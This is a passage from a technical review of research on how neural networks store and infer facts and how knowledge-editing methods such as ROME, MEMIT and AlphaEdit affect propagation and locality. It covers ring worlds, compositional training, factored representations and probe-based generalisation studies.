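| PMET | −4.0 | −1.3 | −48.3 | −54.7 | 6.55 | 6.41 |

The newer editors are much better at corrections, which are what most users want. But they still destroy about half or more of the network's knowledge when they make counterfactual edits at distance 2 or more. AlphaEdit's poor result is less surprising if the network is as crowded as its dimensions suggest, because AlphaEdit's projection may then have few free directions left.

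Distortion rises for all four methods between edit distances 1 and 2. Beyond distance 2, it stays roughly level for AlphaEdit and PMET while accuracy keeps falling, so the claim by Nishi and colleagues that distortion grows with edit distance for all four methods holds only for the first step. The relationship between distortion and accuracy loss also differs between editors. ROME lost 67 points at distance 2 with R(D\*) at 21.93, while AlphaEdit lost 64 points at distance 3 with R(D\*) at only 8.44. In a summary for general readers, Nishi and colleagues suggest using shattering as a warning sign of a risky edit. This could be useful because measuring shattering doesn't require a list of correct answers, but the warning threshold would have to be set separately for each editor.

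### Months and cities in pretrained models

The months of the year also form a ring, and language models represent them as one. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, a clear loop of months first appears at layer 19. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to change the model's answers about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. For example, September comes eight months after January, and edits at distances 1, 2 and 3 changed this answer to August, July and June respectively. They made 36 edits at each distance, one for each combination of starting month and interval, in batches of four.

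As the distance grew, the loop of months became more distorted and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a benchmark of exam-style questions, gradually fell. The loop also became more distorted with distance in Mamba 2.8B, a language model that is not a transformer. The researchers could not run the benchmark on Mamba because it had not been trained to follow instructions.

These results show that the effect is not limited to a tiny network. But the edits are odd corrections, because they shift every answer about an interval by the same amount, so the model treats "eight months later" as seven, while its knowledge of the order of the months is supposed to stay the same. The exam questions presumably have little to do with that order, so the drop in exam scores looks more like general interference from large weight changes than a result of the broken loop.

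An experiment on cities comes closer to ordinary knowledge editing. Nishi and colleagues used ROME on GPT-2 XL to move each of 25 European cities to another country, once to the nearest country in the model's internal map and once to the farthest. The farther move caused about 15 percent more distortion on average. They plotted two edits, moving Paris to Spain and to the United Kingdom, and both made the cities and countries collapse inward. Moving a city to another country breaks no rule like those of the ring, so here too an edit distorted the map without that kind of contradiction. However, distance had a far smaller effect than in the ring world, and the model's map of cities and countries had no recognisable tree shape even before the edits.

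### Rings and families compared

The two synthetic studies seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues found better propagation and locality in networks with relational structure. The ring network could also invert and chain relations, yet it lost most of its knowledge after one edit. An aggressive editor may have destroyed the structure, as Kim and colleagues suggest, but the studies differ in too many ways to confirm this explanation.

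| | Family tree | Rings |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 12 layers, 896 dimensions | 2 layers, 24 dimensions |
| Editor | Fine-tuning of one matrix, tried in each layer | ROME and three related methods, first layer only |
| New fact | Another husband from the same family | An entity one to four places from the right one |
| Consistency of the new fact | Five entailed facts, mostly compatible with the rest | No consistent ring without at least 29 further changes |
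| Separate score for entailed facts | Yes | No |
| Comparison with networks that lack the structure | Yes | No |

ROME isn't clearly the more aggressive editor. Its formula picks the change that disturbs the stored pairs least, and its search for a new value stops once the network gives the new answer. Fine-tuning in the family-tree study also stopped early, when the error on the new sentence was small enough. The networks' capacity to store facts may matter more. The family-tree networks had 3,584 feed-forward directions for 36,000 facts, or about ten facts per direction. The ring network had about 512 directions if it had the standard width.

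The size of the edit is another possible explanation. The ring network lost less than two points at distance 1. Changing a husband to another man from the same family may be a similarly short move in the family-tree networks' internal maps, though nobody has measured that distance.

The ring study also lacks a network that memorised the same facts without learning the rings. Such a network might have lost at least as much accuracy, in which case the structure would not explain the loss. Using ROME on the 27 family-tree networks would show whether relational structure still helps with a different editor. In the ring world, an editor could write all 30 facts of one consistent repair instead of a single contradictory fact. If the network still lost most of its knowledge, the contradiction would probably not be the cause, and the next step would be to try a wider network.

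## Worlds with known rules: which training teaches a model to carry consequences through

The family-tree and ring networks could both work out facts that their training data never stated directly, but neither study explains why some networks learn to do this while others only memorise. Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested one possible cause, the training task, in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* They trained networks on paths through small artificial worlds, and either showed or hid the states in the middle of each path. The networks inferred almost nothing new when those states were visible, but got 96 percent of unseen facts right under three kinds of rule when the states were hidden. Detkov and Thomson studied how a network fills gaps while it learns and made no edits, so anything their results imply about changing a fact it already holds is a prediction.

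### States, actions and a rule

Each world has a finite set of states and a few actions, and each action leads from every state to exactly one state. In the smallest example, the states 0, 1, 2 and 3 can stand for four directions a person might face. The action L, a quarter turn left, subtracts 1, and R, a quarter turn right, adds 1. Turning right from 3 leads back to 0. A single fact, called a transition, is a triple such as (0, R, 1).

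A global constraint is a rule that two sequences of actions lead to the same state from every starting point. In the rotation world, L followed by R has the same effect as doing nothing, and so do four left turns. The network receives only transitions that obey these rules, not the rules themselves.

An unseen transition is entailed if every world that obeys the rule and contains the training transitions also contains it. For example, if (2, L, 1) is in the training data, then (1, R, 2) is entailed, because R undoes L. The list of consequences is therefore exact, so people can't dispute it as they can dispute what else would change if Obama and Trudeau were compatriots.

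The main experiments use worlds of about 1,024 states. Detkov and Thomson build an inverse world by drawing L as a random one-to-one mapping and deriving R from it, so the states have no layout beyond the rule. They also reject worlds that happen to obey other short rules. The networks train on 95 percent of the transitions and are tested on the remaining 5 percent, all of which are entailed.

| Rule | What it requires | Unseen transitions, states shown | Unseen transitions, states hidden |
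|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | A and B always lead to the same state | inferred | 100% |
| Inverse | R undoes L | chance | 96% on average for these three rules |
| Commutativity | F then R leads to the same state as R then F | chance | as above |
| Composition | A then B leads to the same state as C | chance | as above |
| Periodicity | repeating A a fixed number of times leads back to the start | chance | chance |

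### Hiding the states in between

Two left turns from state 2 lead to state 1 and then to state 0. In next-state training, the network receives "2, L" and has to predict 1, then receives "2, L, 1, L" and has to predict 0. Compositional training requires the same two predictions and differs only in leaving the 1 out of the second input, which becomes "2, L, L".

When the 1 is visible, the last state and the last action determine the answer, so a lookup table with one entry per transition is enough. In an inverse world, that table has about 1,950 entries. This is the flat store from the Lyon example. When the 1 is hidden, the network needs a way to apply the second action to the result of the first.

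A model could still memorise whole two-step paths, so hiding the state doesn't force it to learn the rule. Memorising seems to come first. In the inverse world, transformers got all the training transitions right after 1,200 steps but needed 16,000 to get half of the unseen ones right.

Next-state training still failed with larger models and longer training. Detkov and Thomson made the transformer 17 times larger, used up to 8,192 states and doubled the training time, but accuracy on unseen inverse transitions never exceeded 0.4 percent. The largest model reached 97 percent with compositional training. Recurrent networks and a state-space model, which process a sequence without attention, showed the same pattern.

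Compositional training also needs many examples of the rule. In a composition world, accuracy was 93 percent with 922 training transitions that illustrated the rule, 62 percent with 512 and 11 percent with 128. If this holds for language models, they may fail to carry consequences through relations that are rare in their training text.

Periodicity is the clear exception. The networks failed when three, four or five repetitions led back to the start, even when the training paths had eight steps and so contained complete loops. This rules out short training paths as the explanation, but the cause is unknown.

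When a network failed to predict where action A leads from some state, it often gave the state that action B leads to instead. These substitutions accounted for 64 percent of errors after next-state training and 36 percent after compositional training, although the training data showed A and B leading to different states from almost every starting state.

### Rooms and family relations

Detkov and Thomson repeated the comparison with images from AI2-THOR, a simulated 3D home in which an agent steps left, right, forward or back. Walls and furniture sometimes blocked a step, so the rules held only about 80 percent of the time. The test used positions away from obstacles, and the network had to pick the correct next view.

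| Method | Inverse | Commutativity |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the pixels of the current view | 41% | 44% |
| Intermediate views shown | 50% | 51% |
| Intermediate views hidden | 83% | 93% |

The pixel baseline matters because the view from one step to the right looks much like the current view shifted sideways. Next-view training beat that baseline by only 8 points on average. When the networks predicted a position's label instead of its image, which removes most visual cues, next-state training fell to chance and compositional training reached 94 and 98 percent.

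For language, they fine-tuned models with 270 million to 4 billion weights on relations between 512 renamed people from Wikidata. One version of the training text included the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left Ines out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions also stated single facts. With the middle person included, the models got about 1 percent of the unseen facts right. Leaving that person out raised accuracy to 45 percent for the inverse relations predecessor and successor, and to 73 percent for grandparents.

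The result for grandparents is less impressive than it looks, because the training text states that Dana's parent's parent is Vera, though never that Dana's grandparent is Vera. A model only has to learn that the two phrases mean the same thing. To check how much this shortcut helps, Detkov and Thomson removed the corresponding paths from an artificial composition world. Accuracy fell from 92 to 50 percent, so the networks could still combine separate facts, but much less reliably. Detkov and Thomson did not run this check on the language models. An edit creates consequences that the training text never stated in any phrasing, so the 50 percent figure is probably the better guide to editing.

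Neither version of the text taught the models to infer children from parents or parents from children. A parent can have several children, so the relation branches. The scoring ignored a person's other correct children, so naming a sibling can't explain the failure. In an artificial family where every parent had one child, compositional training reached 99 percent. Giving each parent a 10 percent chance of a second child lowered this to 63 percent, and a 75 percent chance lowered it to almost zero. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the drop, because half of the held-out facts in that world were about someone's parent, and each person had only one parent.

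Kim and colleagues found networks that inferred fathers and mothers, but none of the relations in their data branched. Branching relations are common in ordinary knowledge, such as the one linking the Lyon firm to its 100 employees.

### Inference in rounds

Some consequences follow only from other consequences. Detkov and Thomson define the proof depth of an unseen transition as the smallest number of rounds needed to derive it, where each round can use everything derived in earlier rounds. Suppose F is a step forward, R is a step to the right, and their order doesn't matter.

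| Round | Known transitions | Both routes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, F, 0), (0, R, 2), (1, R, 3) | From 1, F then R leads to 2, so R then F must too | (3, F, 2) |
| 2 | (3, F, 2) from round 1, (2, R, 4), (3, R, 5) | From 3, F then R leads to 4, so R then F must too | (5, F, 4) |

(3, F, 2) has depth 1 and (5, F, 4) has depth 2, unless other transitions allow them to be inferred at a lower depth. All the results above are for depth 1. To test deeper inferences, they built commutative worlds with unseen transitions at depths 1 to 8 and trained transformers for ten times as long as before. With two-step training paths, accuracy was 95 percent at depth 1, 49 percent at depth 2, 15 percent at depth 3 and 5 percent at depth 4. At depths 5 to 8, it was no better than chance.

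Longer training paths raised accuracy. With three-step paths, accuracy at depth 2 rose by 43 points, and with four-step paths it was 95 percent. At the greatest depths, accuracy levelled off at roughly 10 percent with three steps and 20 percent with four.

Part of this gain may come from shortening the inference. In the example, F, R, R leads from 1 through 0 and 2 to 4, and all three transitions are in the training data. A network that has learned to ignore the order of three actions could predict that R, R, F also leads from 1 to 4. That gives the answer for F from state 5 without first working out F from state 3. A two-step path is too short to allow this shortcut.

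But the order in which the networks learned the transitions suggests that they mostly worked in rounds. With four-step paths, they reached half of their final accuracy at depth 1 after 26,000 training steps, at depth 2 after 50,000 and at depth 3 after 102,000. The networks made only 3 percent of their correct inferences without having learned the unseen transitions those inferences depend on. When Detkov and Thomson shuffled transitions of the same depth, which keeps the timing but breaks the dependencies, the figure was 11 percent.

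### Is hiding the middle step necessary?

*Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space* (Guu, Miller and Liang, 2015), which predates transformers, represented people and places as vectors and relations as operations on them. Models trained on single facts often failed on chains of facts, even when every link was in the training data. Training on whole chains, with the intermediate entities left out, largely fixed this and usually also improved predictions of missing single facts.

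The ring network of Nishi and colleagues fits this account too. Many of its training sequences left out the entity between two relations.

The networks of Kim and colleagues fit less well, because some of them inferred the missing parents once weight decay was high enough, even though they trained on single facts with nothing hidden. Detkov and Thomson report no runs that vary weight decay, so next-state training might do better with more weight decay. The sentences that Ma and colleagues added to their data also worked with the usual training task.

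Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) provide a different kind of counterexample in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. Their networks memorised a graph with many separate paths from one root. Even when training covered only single links, so that the first and last points of a path never appeared together, the networks gave those two points similar vectors. Global structure can therefore arise from local training. But for large graphs the researchers had to state every link in both directions, so the networks did not have to infer inverses. The researchers also suggest that storing facts interdependently in this way may make them harder to edit, as it seemed to in the ring world.

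The order of the training data can also matter. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned pretrained models on sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The models could then produce the implication that people in his city speak Japanese. In another experiment, models learned to draw a new kind of implication when the facts came before their implications in training, but not when all the implications came first. The proposed reason is that a model learns to use stored facts by being trained on the consequences of facts it has already learned. But John Doe is invented, so the models had no old answer to replace.

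Hiding states is thus one effective way to teach this kind of inference, and probably not the only one. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) leave the inputs visible and train a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. They report more compact world models and better planning than with next-token training alone. Testing this method in the constraint worlds would show whether it also helps a model infer entailed facts.

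### From unseen facts to edited ones

The consequences of an edit usually have an old answer to replace, unlike a held-out transition. For example, in a composition world where C means A followed by B, if A leads from 20 to 7 and B leads from 7 to 41, then C leads from 20 to 41. An editor changes the first fact so that A leads from 20 to 12. If B leads from 12 to 88, C must now lead from 20 to 88. With 1,024 states and three actions, there are 3,072 transitions. The edit changes one directly and another by entailment, and the other 3,070 should stay the same.

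This would be a cleaner test than the existing ones because the edit contradicts nothing else, unlike the edits in the ring world, and its consequence is certain, unlike the occupations in Hase and colleagues' world, which are only likely. A network given next-state training should still answer 41, as a flat store would, while one given compositional training should answer 88 if it computes C from A and B.

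That condition might not hold. The network may compute only the answers that were missing from its training data and store the rest separately. Existing tests can't detect this because they cover only the missing answers. An experiment could compare edits that should change an answer stated in the training data with edits that should change an answer the network had inferred. If only the inferred answers changed, the network would have learned the rule, but stored copies of the old answers would be blocking the edits.

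The comparison also needs a next-state network that can make the same inferences, perhaps one trained with strong weight decay. If its edits propagated equally well, the ability to infer would matter more than the training task. Adding a rule that C followed by D equals E would put a second consequence two rounds from the edit. Based on the results on proof depth, E should update less often than C, and longer training paths should reduce the difference.

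Locality is harder to predict, because Detkov and Thomson did not measure whether the networks represent states and actions separately. The copying errors are a concern because if a network partly confuses A with B, an edit to where A leads from state 20 may also change where B leads from there. Compositional training reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them, so it would be useful to compare B's transition from state 20 with its 1,023 other transitions after the edit. Damage concentrated at state 20 would suggest that the network confuses the two actions, while evenly spread damage would suggest general interference.

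## Hidden factors and drawn images: do networks separate the parts of their world?

Two groups have directly studied whether networks keep the parts of their world separate, though neither edited a stored fact. They reached nearly opposite conclusions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found that small transformers track independent hidden processes in separate subspaces. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found that networks trained to draw a picture mixed its parts together, although other networks drew the same picture with the parts neatly separated. Both findings can be right, because the networks learned from very different data and the two groups measured different things.

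### Five processes behind one token

Shai and colleagues built a world from five random processes that run side by side. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols and the other two each emit one of four, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations. The network receives only a single token for each combination, such as "token 347", with no indication that the token has parts.

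To predict the next token well, the network has to estimate the hidden state of each process from the tokens so far. A process with three possible states requires three probabilities, but these add up to 1, so two numbers are enough. (Two of the five processes are a generalisation without ordinary states, but they also require two numbers.) If the network tracks all five processes jointly, it needs a probability for each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states, which makes 242 free numbers. If it tracks each process separately, it needs only 5 × 2 = 10. For N processes with d₁, …, d_N states, the two counts are

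joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

The factored version loses nothing if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that once the token is known, the network can update its estimate for each process separately.

For example, suppose two hidden lamps, A and B, are each equally likely to be on or off. An observer receives a report on both, and each half of the report is right 80 percent of the time. After the report "A on, B off", A is on with probability 0.8, B is off with probability 0.8, and both are true with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The joint probability can therefore be worked out from one number per lamp. Now suppose that half the time a fault replaces the report with one of the four possible reports, picked at random.

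| Probability after the report "A on, B off" | A on, B off | A on, B on | A off, B off | A off, B on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| Faults half the time | 0.445 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.145 |
| Faults half the time, one number per lamp | 0.4225 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 | 0.1225 |

With faults, each half of the report is right with probability 0.65, but both are right with probability 0.445, not the 0.4225 expected if they were independent. If the report was right about A, a fault is less likely, so the report is more likely to be right about B. An observer who keeps only one number per lamp can't represent this dependence.

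In the notation of Shai and colleagues, the condition for two processes is

T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix that updates the joint estimate after token x, and ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The processes may still influence each other. One can respond to the symbols another emits, as long as the token reveals those symbols.

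### Ten dimensions instead of 242

Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95 percent of the variation in the network's internal states, and after training it took 11. By this measure, a factored representation should take 10 dimensions and a joint one 135, rather than its full 242, because many of the joint dimensions contribute little. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation. But a network with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so lack of room doesn't explain the factoring.

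Shai and colleagues then varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed, and counted the dimensions in which the internal state moved. The five counts added up to 14, and all the movements together filled 12 dimensions, so the subspaces overlapped only slightly. The two main directions for each process became nearly perpendicular to those of the other processes. Factoring also appeared when each process in a chain depended on the earlier ones.

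The researchers also replaced some tokens with random ones, like the faulty reports about the lamps. Within a few hundred training steps, the networks settled into about ten dimensions at every noise level. With 20 percent random tokens they stayed close to ten, but with more noise they later spread into more dimensions and predicted better. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring, even when it makes their predictions less accurate. The early factoring is well supported, but it may have a simpler explanation. One number per lamp captures most of what the observer can know, and gradient descent may learn the most useful part first.

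### Changing the estimate for one process

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended this work to processes whose outputs become each other's next inputs. They proved that the estimates still factor if the observer sees every output, and found that transformers again kept them in separate subspaces. In one experiment, several processes passed symbols around a ring. A joint representation of N processes has 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions and a factored one has 8N, which for three processes gives 728 and 24. With three to five processes, the networks used almost exactly the factored number.

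They also changed the network's estimate for one process at a time:

h′ = h + E(b′ − b)

Here h is the internal state, b is the estimate for one process, b′ is the estimate for the same process from an unrelated sequence, and E is a fitted matrix that converts estimates into internal states. The researchers compared the network's new predictions with the correct ones for a world in which only that estimate had changed. In the main experiment, the edit closed about 98 percent of the gap between the old predictions and the correct new ones. This figure includes predictions of both processes' next symbols, so it would have been lower if the edit had disturbed the other process. Partial edits gave intermediate predictions.

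The method failed for one type of process. In one arrangement, it closed 74 and 90 percent of the gap for the two processes. In the other, it closed 69 percent of the gap for one process but widened it by 41 percent for the other, making the predictions worse than with no edit. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why the method failed in that case.

These edits changed activations in the last layer, after which the network only rescales its internal state and reads out a prediction. The test is therefore easier than flipping a disc in Othello-GPT, where later layers still had to compute the legal moves. It also doesn't show whether a changed estimate would carry over to later steps.

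Factoring also depended on which outputs the network received. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one process's outputs, the number of dimensions needed for the best possible predictions rose from 8 to about 22, and the trained networks' internal states spread from 16 dimensions on average to about 27. Similarly, when someone hears only one side of a phone call, their guesses about what the other person said are tied to their guesses about how the speaker is reacting. Hidden outputs can therefore make it harder to keep parts separate, even though hidden states helped Detkov and Thomson's networks infer new facts. Ordinary text leaves out a great deal, so language models may often have this difficulty.

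### Two ways to draw a skull

Kumar and colleagues studied networks that each draw a single picture. The network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Each neuron's activity can also be displayed as an image, which makes the inside of the network unusually easy to inspect.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 images and chose the ones they liked, and the site made mutated copies of the networks that drew them. Visitors had no target image and could continue from other people's results. This is an example of open-ended evolution, a search that collects interesting results without a fixed goal. Kumar and colleagues took the networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They converted each to an ordinary layered design, gave a copy random weights, and used gradient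 descent to train the copy to reproduce the picture. The copies' pictures looked practically identical to the originals.

The two networks looked very different internally. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and the neurons showed irregular patches with fine detail unrelated to the skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network holds the same information in several disconnected places, such as once for each side of the face. "Entangled" means the same as in the first section. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which holds each regularity once and keeps independent parts separate.

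They then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved networks, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, changing another made it wink, and changing another swung the apple's stem. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the picture. Even the weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. The researchers chose the published examples to show both kinds of network at their best, and released the full set. They found the same contrast when they changed weights in random directions, so the contrast doesn't depend on varying single weights. Training with a more standard type of neuron also produced disorganised patterns.

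The comparison is striking, but it rests on three pictures and mostly on visual judgement. The evolved networks also had an advantage in this test. Picbreeder's mutations included changes to weights, and visitors kept the mutants they liked. Many generations of selection could therefore favour networks in which weight changes produce good-looking pictures, whereas nothing in the other networks' training rewarded this.

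Gradient descent may not be the cause, since Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which evolution towards a fixed target image also produced bloated networks. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) kept gradient descent but added a second network that learns to compress the first one's internal states, and trained the first network to be easy to compress. The first network then drew the butterfly with much more regular internals. The same method helped a transformer learn division modulo 97, where the answer is always a whole number from 0 to 96. Transformers often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay, the fastest version of the method reached 99 percent accuracy on new examples in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps.

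### From a picture to a language model

Kumar and colleagues compare the whole picture to everything a language model can do, and each pixel to one question. The analogy shows that perfect answers don't guarantee well-organised internals, but it doesn't show how language models are organised. The drawing networks are tiny, and each learns one picture and is trained on every pixel it is tested on. A language model is trained on many versions of the same regularity and has to answer questions that weren't in its training data, which may favour a more unified solution. Kumar and colleagues discuss this possibility but leave it open.

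Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time, as if it used different procedures for the two. GPT-4 gets both right. They say this could mean that the procedures have merged, or only that training has covered more cases. If either explanation is possible, correct answers can't count against their hypothesis, and only inspecting the network could settle the matter.

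### Why a patchwork can last

In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (2026), the philosopher Freeborn explains why a network might or might not find a unified solution. Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which also appears in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), claims that networks usually understand a domain in disconnected pieces. The argument has three steps. First, large networks have room for a patchwork of local solutions, since they can memorise even random labels. Second, training makes small adjustments, which tend to find local solutions before general ones. Third, once a patchwork gives the right answers, the training objective does not reward reorganising it.

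On this view, a network unifies its knowledge only if something pushes it towards simpler solutions and the domain has a simple regularity that the network can represent. Freeborn tentatively adds a third condition, that the input format preserves the regularity. In the main example, a transformer trained on modular addition with weight decay first memorised its training examples and much later switched to one procedure for all of them. Kim and colleagues' family-tree networks fit this account fairly well, because they inferred missing parents only when weight decay was high enough.

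Weight decay can't be essential, though. Freeborn says that without it the network goes on memorising indefinitely, but Sheppard and colleagues cite cases of grokking without it. Shai and colleagues also used no weight decay, and their networks factored almost immediately. A version of Freeborn's argument can still account for this. Shai and colleagues' world has about 10²¹ possible sequences of eight tokens, so a network can't memorise them all, and the factored solution is much easier because it tracks ten numbers instead of 242. In the drawing task, by contrast, a patchwork can get all 65,536 pixels right, and the network never has to draw anything else.

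### Different data and different measurements

The five processes vary independently, and the network is trained on a huge number of their combinations, which gives it evidence of where one part ends and the next begins. The skull's mouth never opens in the training data, so nothing in the data indicates that it is a separate part. But the data can't explain everything, because the skull's symmetry is visible in the picture, though imperfect, and the trained network still didn't use it internally.

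A transformer's output format may also favour factoring. A language model gives each token a score and then exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. If it adds one score for each process, the exponential turns that sum into a product of separate probabilities, which is what independent processes require. The drawing networks output colours directly, with no similar rule for combining the eyes with the mouth.

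The two groups also tested different properties. Shai and colleagues tested for factoring by asking whether estimates for different processes occupy different subspaces. They didn't test for unification, which is whether the network reuses one mechanism for similar processes. Three of their five processes were of the same kind, and a factored network could still be fractured if it kept a separate copy of the same procedure for each of those three.

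Finally, Kumar and colleagues examined both each neuron's activity and the effects of changing weights, while Shai and colleagues did not test weight changes. A network can keep its activations separate but compute them with shared weights, which is probably why one edit damaged all three rings in Nishi and colleagues' network. Shai and colleagues' finding is therefore better evidence about edits to activations than about lasting edits to weights.

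### What each finding predicts for an edit

If a language model factored its knowledge as these transformers do, changing its internal state in one subspace should leave unrelated facts alone. This prediction concerns locality and has little bearing on propagation, because independent facts don't entail one another. A lasting edit could change how often one of the five processes moves between two of its states. The correct new predictions for that process would be known exactly, and the predictions for the other four should stay the same.

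The fractured entangled account predicts both kinds of editing failure. If a network stores a fact in several disconnected places, an edit may change only one of them, as the superficial edits found by Xie and colleagues apparently did. If different facts share weights, editing one will also damage unrelated ones.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, came closest to testing this on the drawing networks. They fine-tuned a network to change only part of an image, for example to open the skull's mouth, then trained it back to the original. They repeated this 30 times, measuring the damage to the rest of the original image after each return. On four changes that suited the evolved networks' structure, those networks suffered clearly less damage than networks trained from scratch. The four changes came from varying a single weight in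 the evolved networks, which could have favoured them, but the advantage also held for two new targets made with an image editor. In the mouth task, that weight was also not among those that moved most during fine-tuning.

The advantage disappeared when the change didn't fit the structure. Painting an X on one side of the skull heavily damaged every type of network. So a network that has unified a regularity may be easy to edit when the new fact follows that regularity but hard to edit when the fact is an exception. For instance, if the Lyon firm moved to Osaka but one employee stayed behind, the factored store would need an extra entry for that person.

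The score also doesn't measure propagation, as a simpler task from the same paper helps to show. Lehman and Stanley built a network by hand to compute |x|, the size of a number without its sign, and fine-tuned it only on positive numbers. It kept its accuracy on negative numbers when they changed the slope in small steps. A simplified version of such a network is

y = k(a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, −x))

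with k, a and b all starting at 1. The weight k is shared by both sides, while a affects only positive numbers and b only negative ones. Suppose training on positive numbers lowers their slope, ka, from 1 to 0.25. Gradient descent in small steps changes k and a equally, so both become 0.5. The slope for negative numbers, kb, is then 0.5, which is neither the old value nor the new one. Training back to a slope of 1 restores everything, and the test finds no damage. Half of the change went into the shared weight and half into a weight for one side only, so the edit propagated only partway even in a network built to be symmetric.

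## How separately pretrained language models hold their facts

Nobody knows the full structure of the ordinary text that language models are pretrained on, so researchers can't compare such a model's internal state with a known correct one. They can still measure whether the facts of a relation, such as which continent each city is on, share a structure that the model can use to learn something new. They can also measure how much two facts overlap, which causes an edit to one to disturb the other.

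Some relations have a shared structure that supports new learning, but models can recall others without being able to build on them. Facts about the same subject overlap heavily, and common editing methods often damage some while changing others. Splitting a subject's representation before the edit reduces this damage, but there is little evidence that it helps the model update other facts that follow from the edit.

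### If Paris is a crab, what is Munich?

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested which known facts a model can use when it learns new ones. They took a relation the model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and assigned a random animal to each answer, for example a crab to Europe and a zebra to Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on sentences about an imaginary novel in which every place has an animal emblem. The model learned that the emblem of Paris shows a crab, but none of the sentences included the fact that the animals stand for continents. Finally, they tested whether the model would also choose the crab for Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning sentences.

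The experiment was repeated for 70 relations in each of eleven models with 2 billion to 27 billion weights, which produced 770 fine-tuned models. Each one saw every training fact 80 times, in four wordings, and was tested with a fifth wording. All of them learned their training subjects perfectly, so incomplete training can't explain failures on the held-out subjects. Only 13 of the 770 got every held-out subject right.

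Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how easily a linear probe could read the original answers from each model. They recorded the model's internal state at the last piece of the subject's name, reduced it to 16 numbers, and trained the probe to predict the continent from them. The score is the probe's accuracy on subjects it had not seen, minus the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer. Across the 70 relations, this score correlated strongly with how well the model labelled held-out subjects. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation among the eleven models.

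| Held fixed in the comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| How well the model recalls the original relation | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Number of different answers | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Number of training subjects | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| How often the subjects occur in pretraining text | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| All four | 0.70 to 0.82 |

The frequencies come from one open collection of text, so they are only a rough guide to what each model saw. The choice of animals as labels hardly mattered. When Mehri and Schütze used 13 other kinds of word with their smallest model, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

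### Known facts that support no new learning

Recall was a weaker predictor, correlating with success on the held-out subjects at 0.63 to 0.74, and at 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for the probe score. Mehri and Schütze therefore distinguish active facts, which support new learning, from inert ones, which the model can recall but not build on in a given task.

A plausible explanation is that only one of the two questions mentions location. To complete "Munich is located in", the model can combine the name with the words after it and look up an answer for that pair. A separate entry for each city would be enough. The question about the emblem may never trigger that lookup. The model can still treat Munich like Paris if its internal states for European cities share a component. Fine-tuning on several European cities can then attach "crab" to that component, so Munich gets the label too. If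 the cities share no component at that point, fine-tuning has to attach the label to each one's own features, and the label doesn't carry over to Munich.

The errors give this some support. If a model assigns a zebra to Munich, the mistake corresponds to placing Munich in Asia. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5 percent of 37,571 errors, compared with 8.8 percent when the wrong answers were shuffled among subjects. The original model's top three accounted for 11.5 percent, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling. The errors therefore match the probe more closely than they match recall, though most match neither.

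The main correlation is less surprising than its size suggests, because the probe and the fine-tuned model both learn to sort the same subjects into the same groups and then have to sort new ones. Also, no one tested whether making a relation more or less linear changed generalisation.

The experiment also doesn't test edits. Nothing entails that Munich's emblem is a crab, since a novelist could choose any animal. The model had no old emblem to replace, and it saw at least four examples for each label, whereas an edit usually supplies one fact. A follow-up could teach a model the emblems and then use an ordinary editor to change Munich's location to Asia. If the model then answered that Munich's emblem is a zebra, the edit would have changed the component that the label depends on. If it still answered crab, the edit might have changed only its answer to the direct question of where Munich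 is.

A high probe score doesn't guarantee good locality either. Each probe reads one relation, and the probes for a city's continent and its language may rely on the same directions.

### Two scores for overlap

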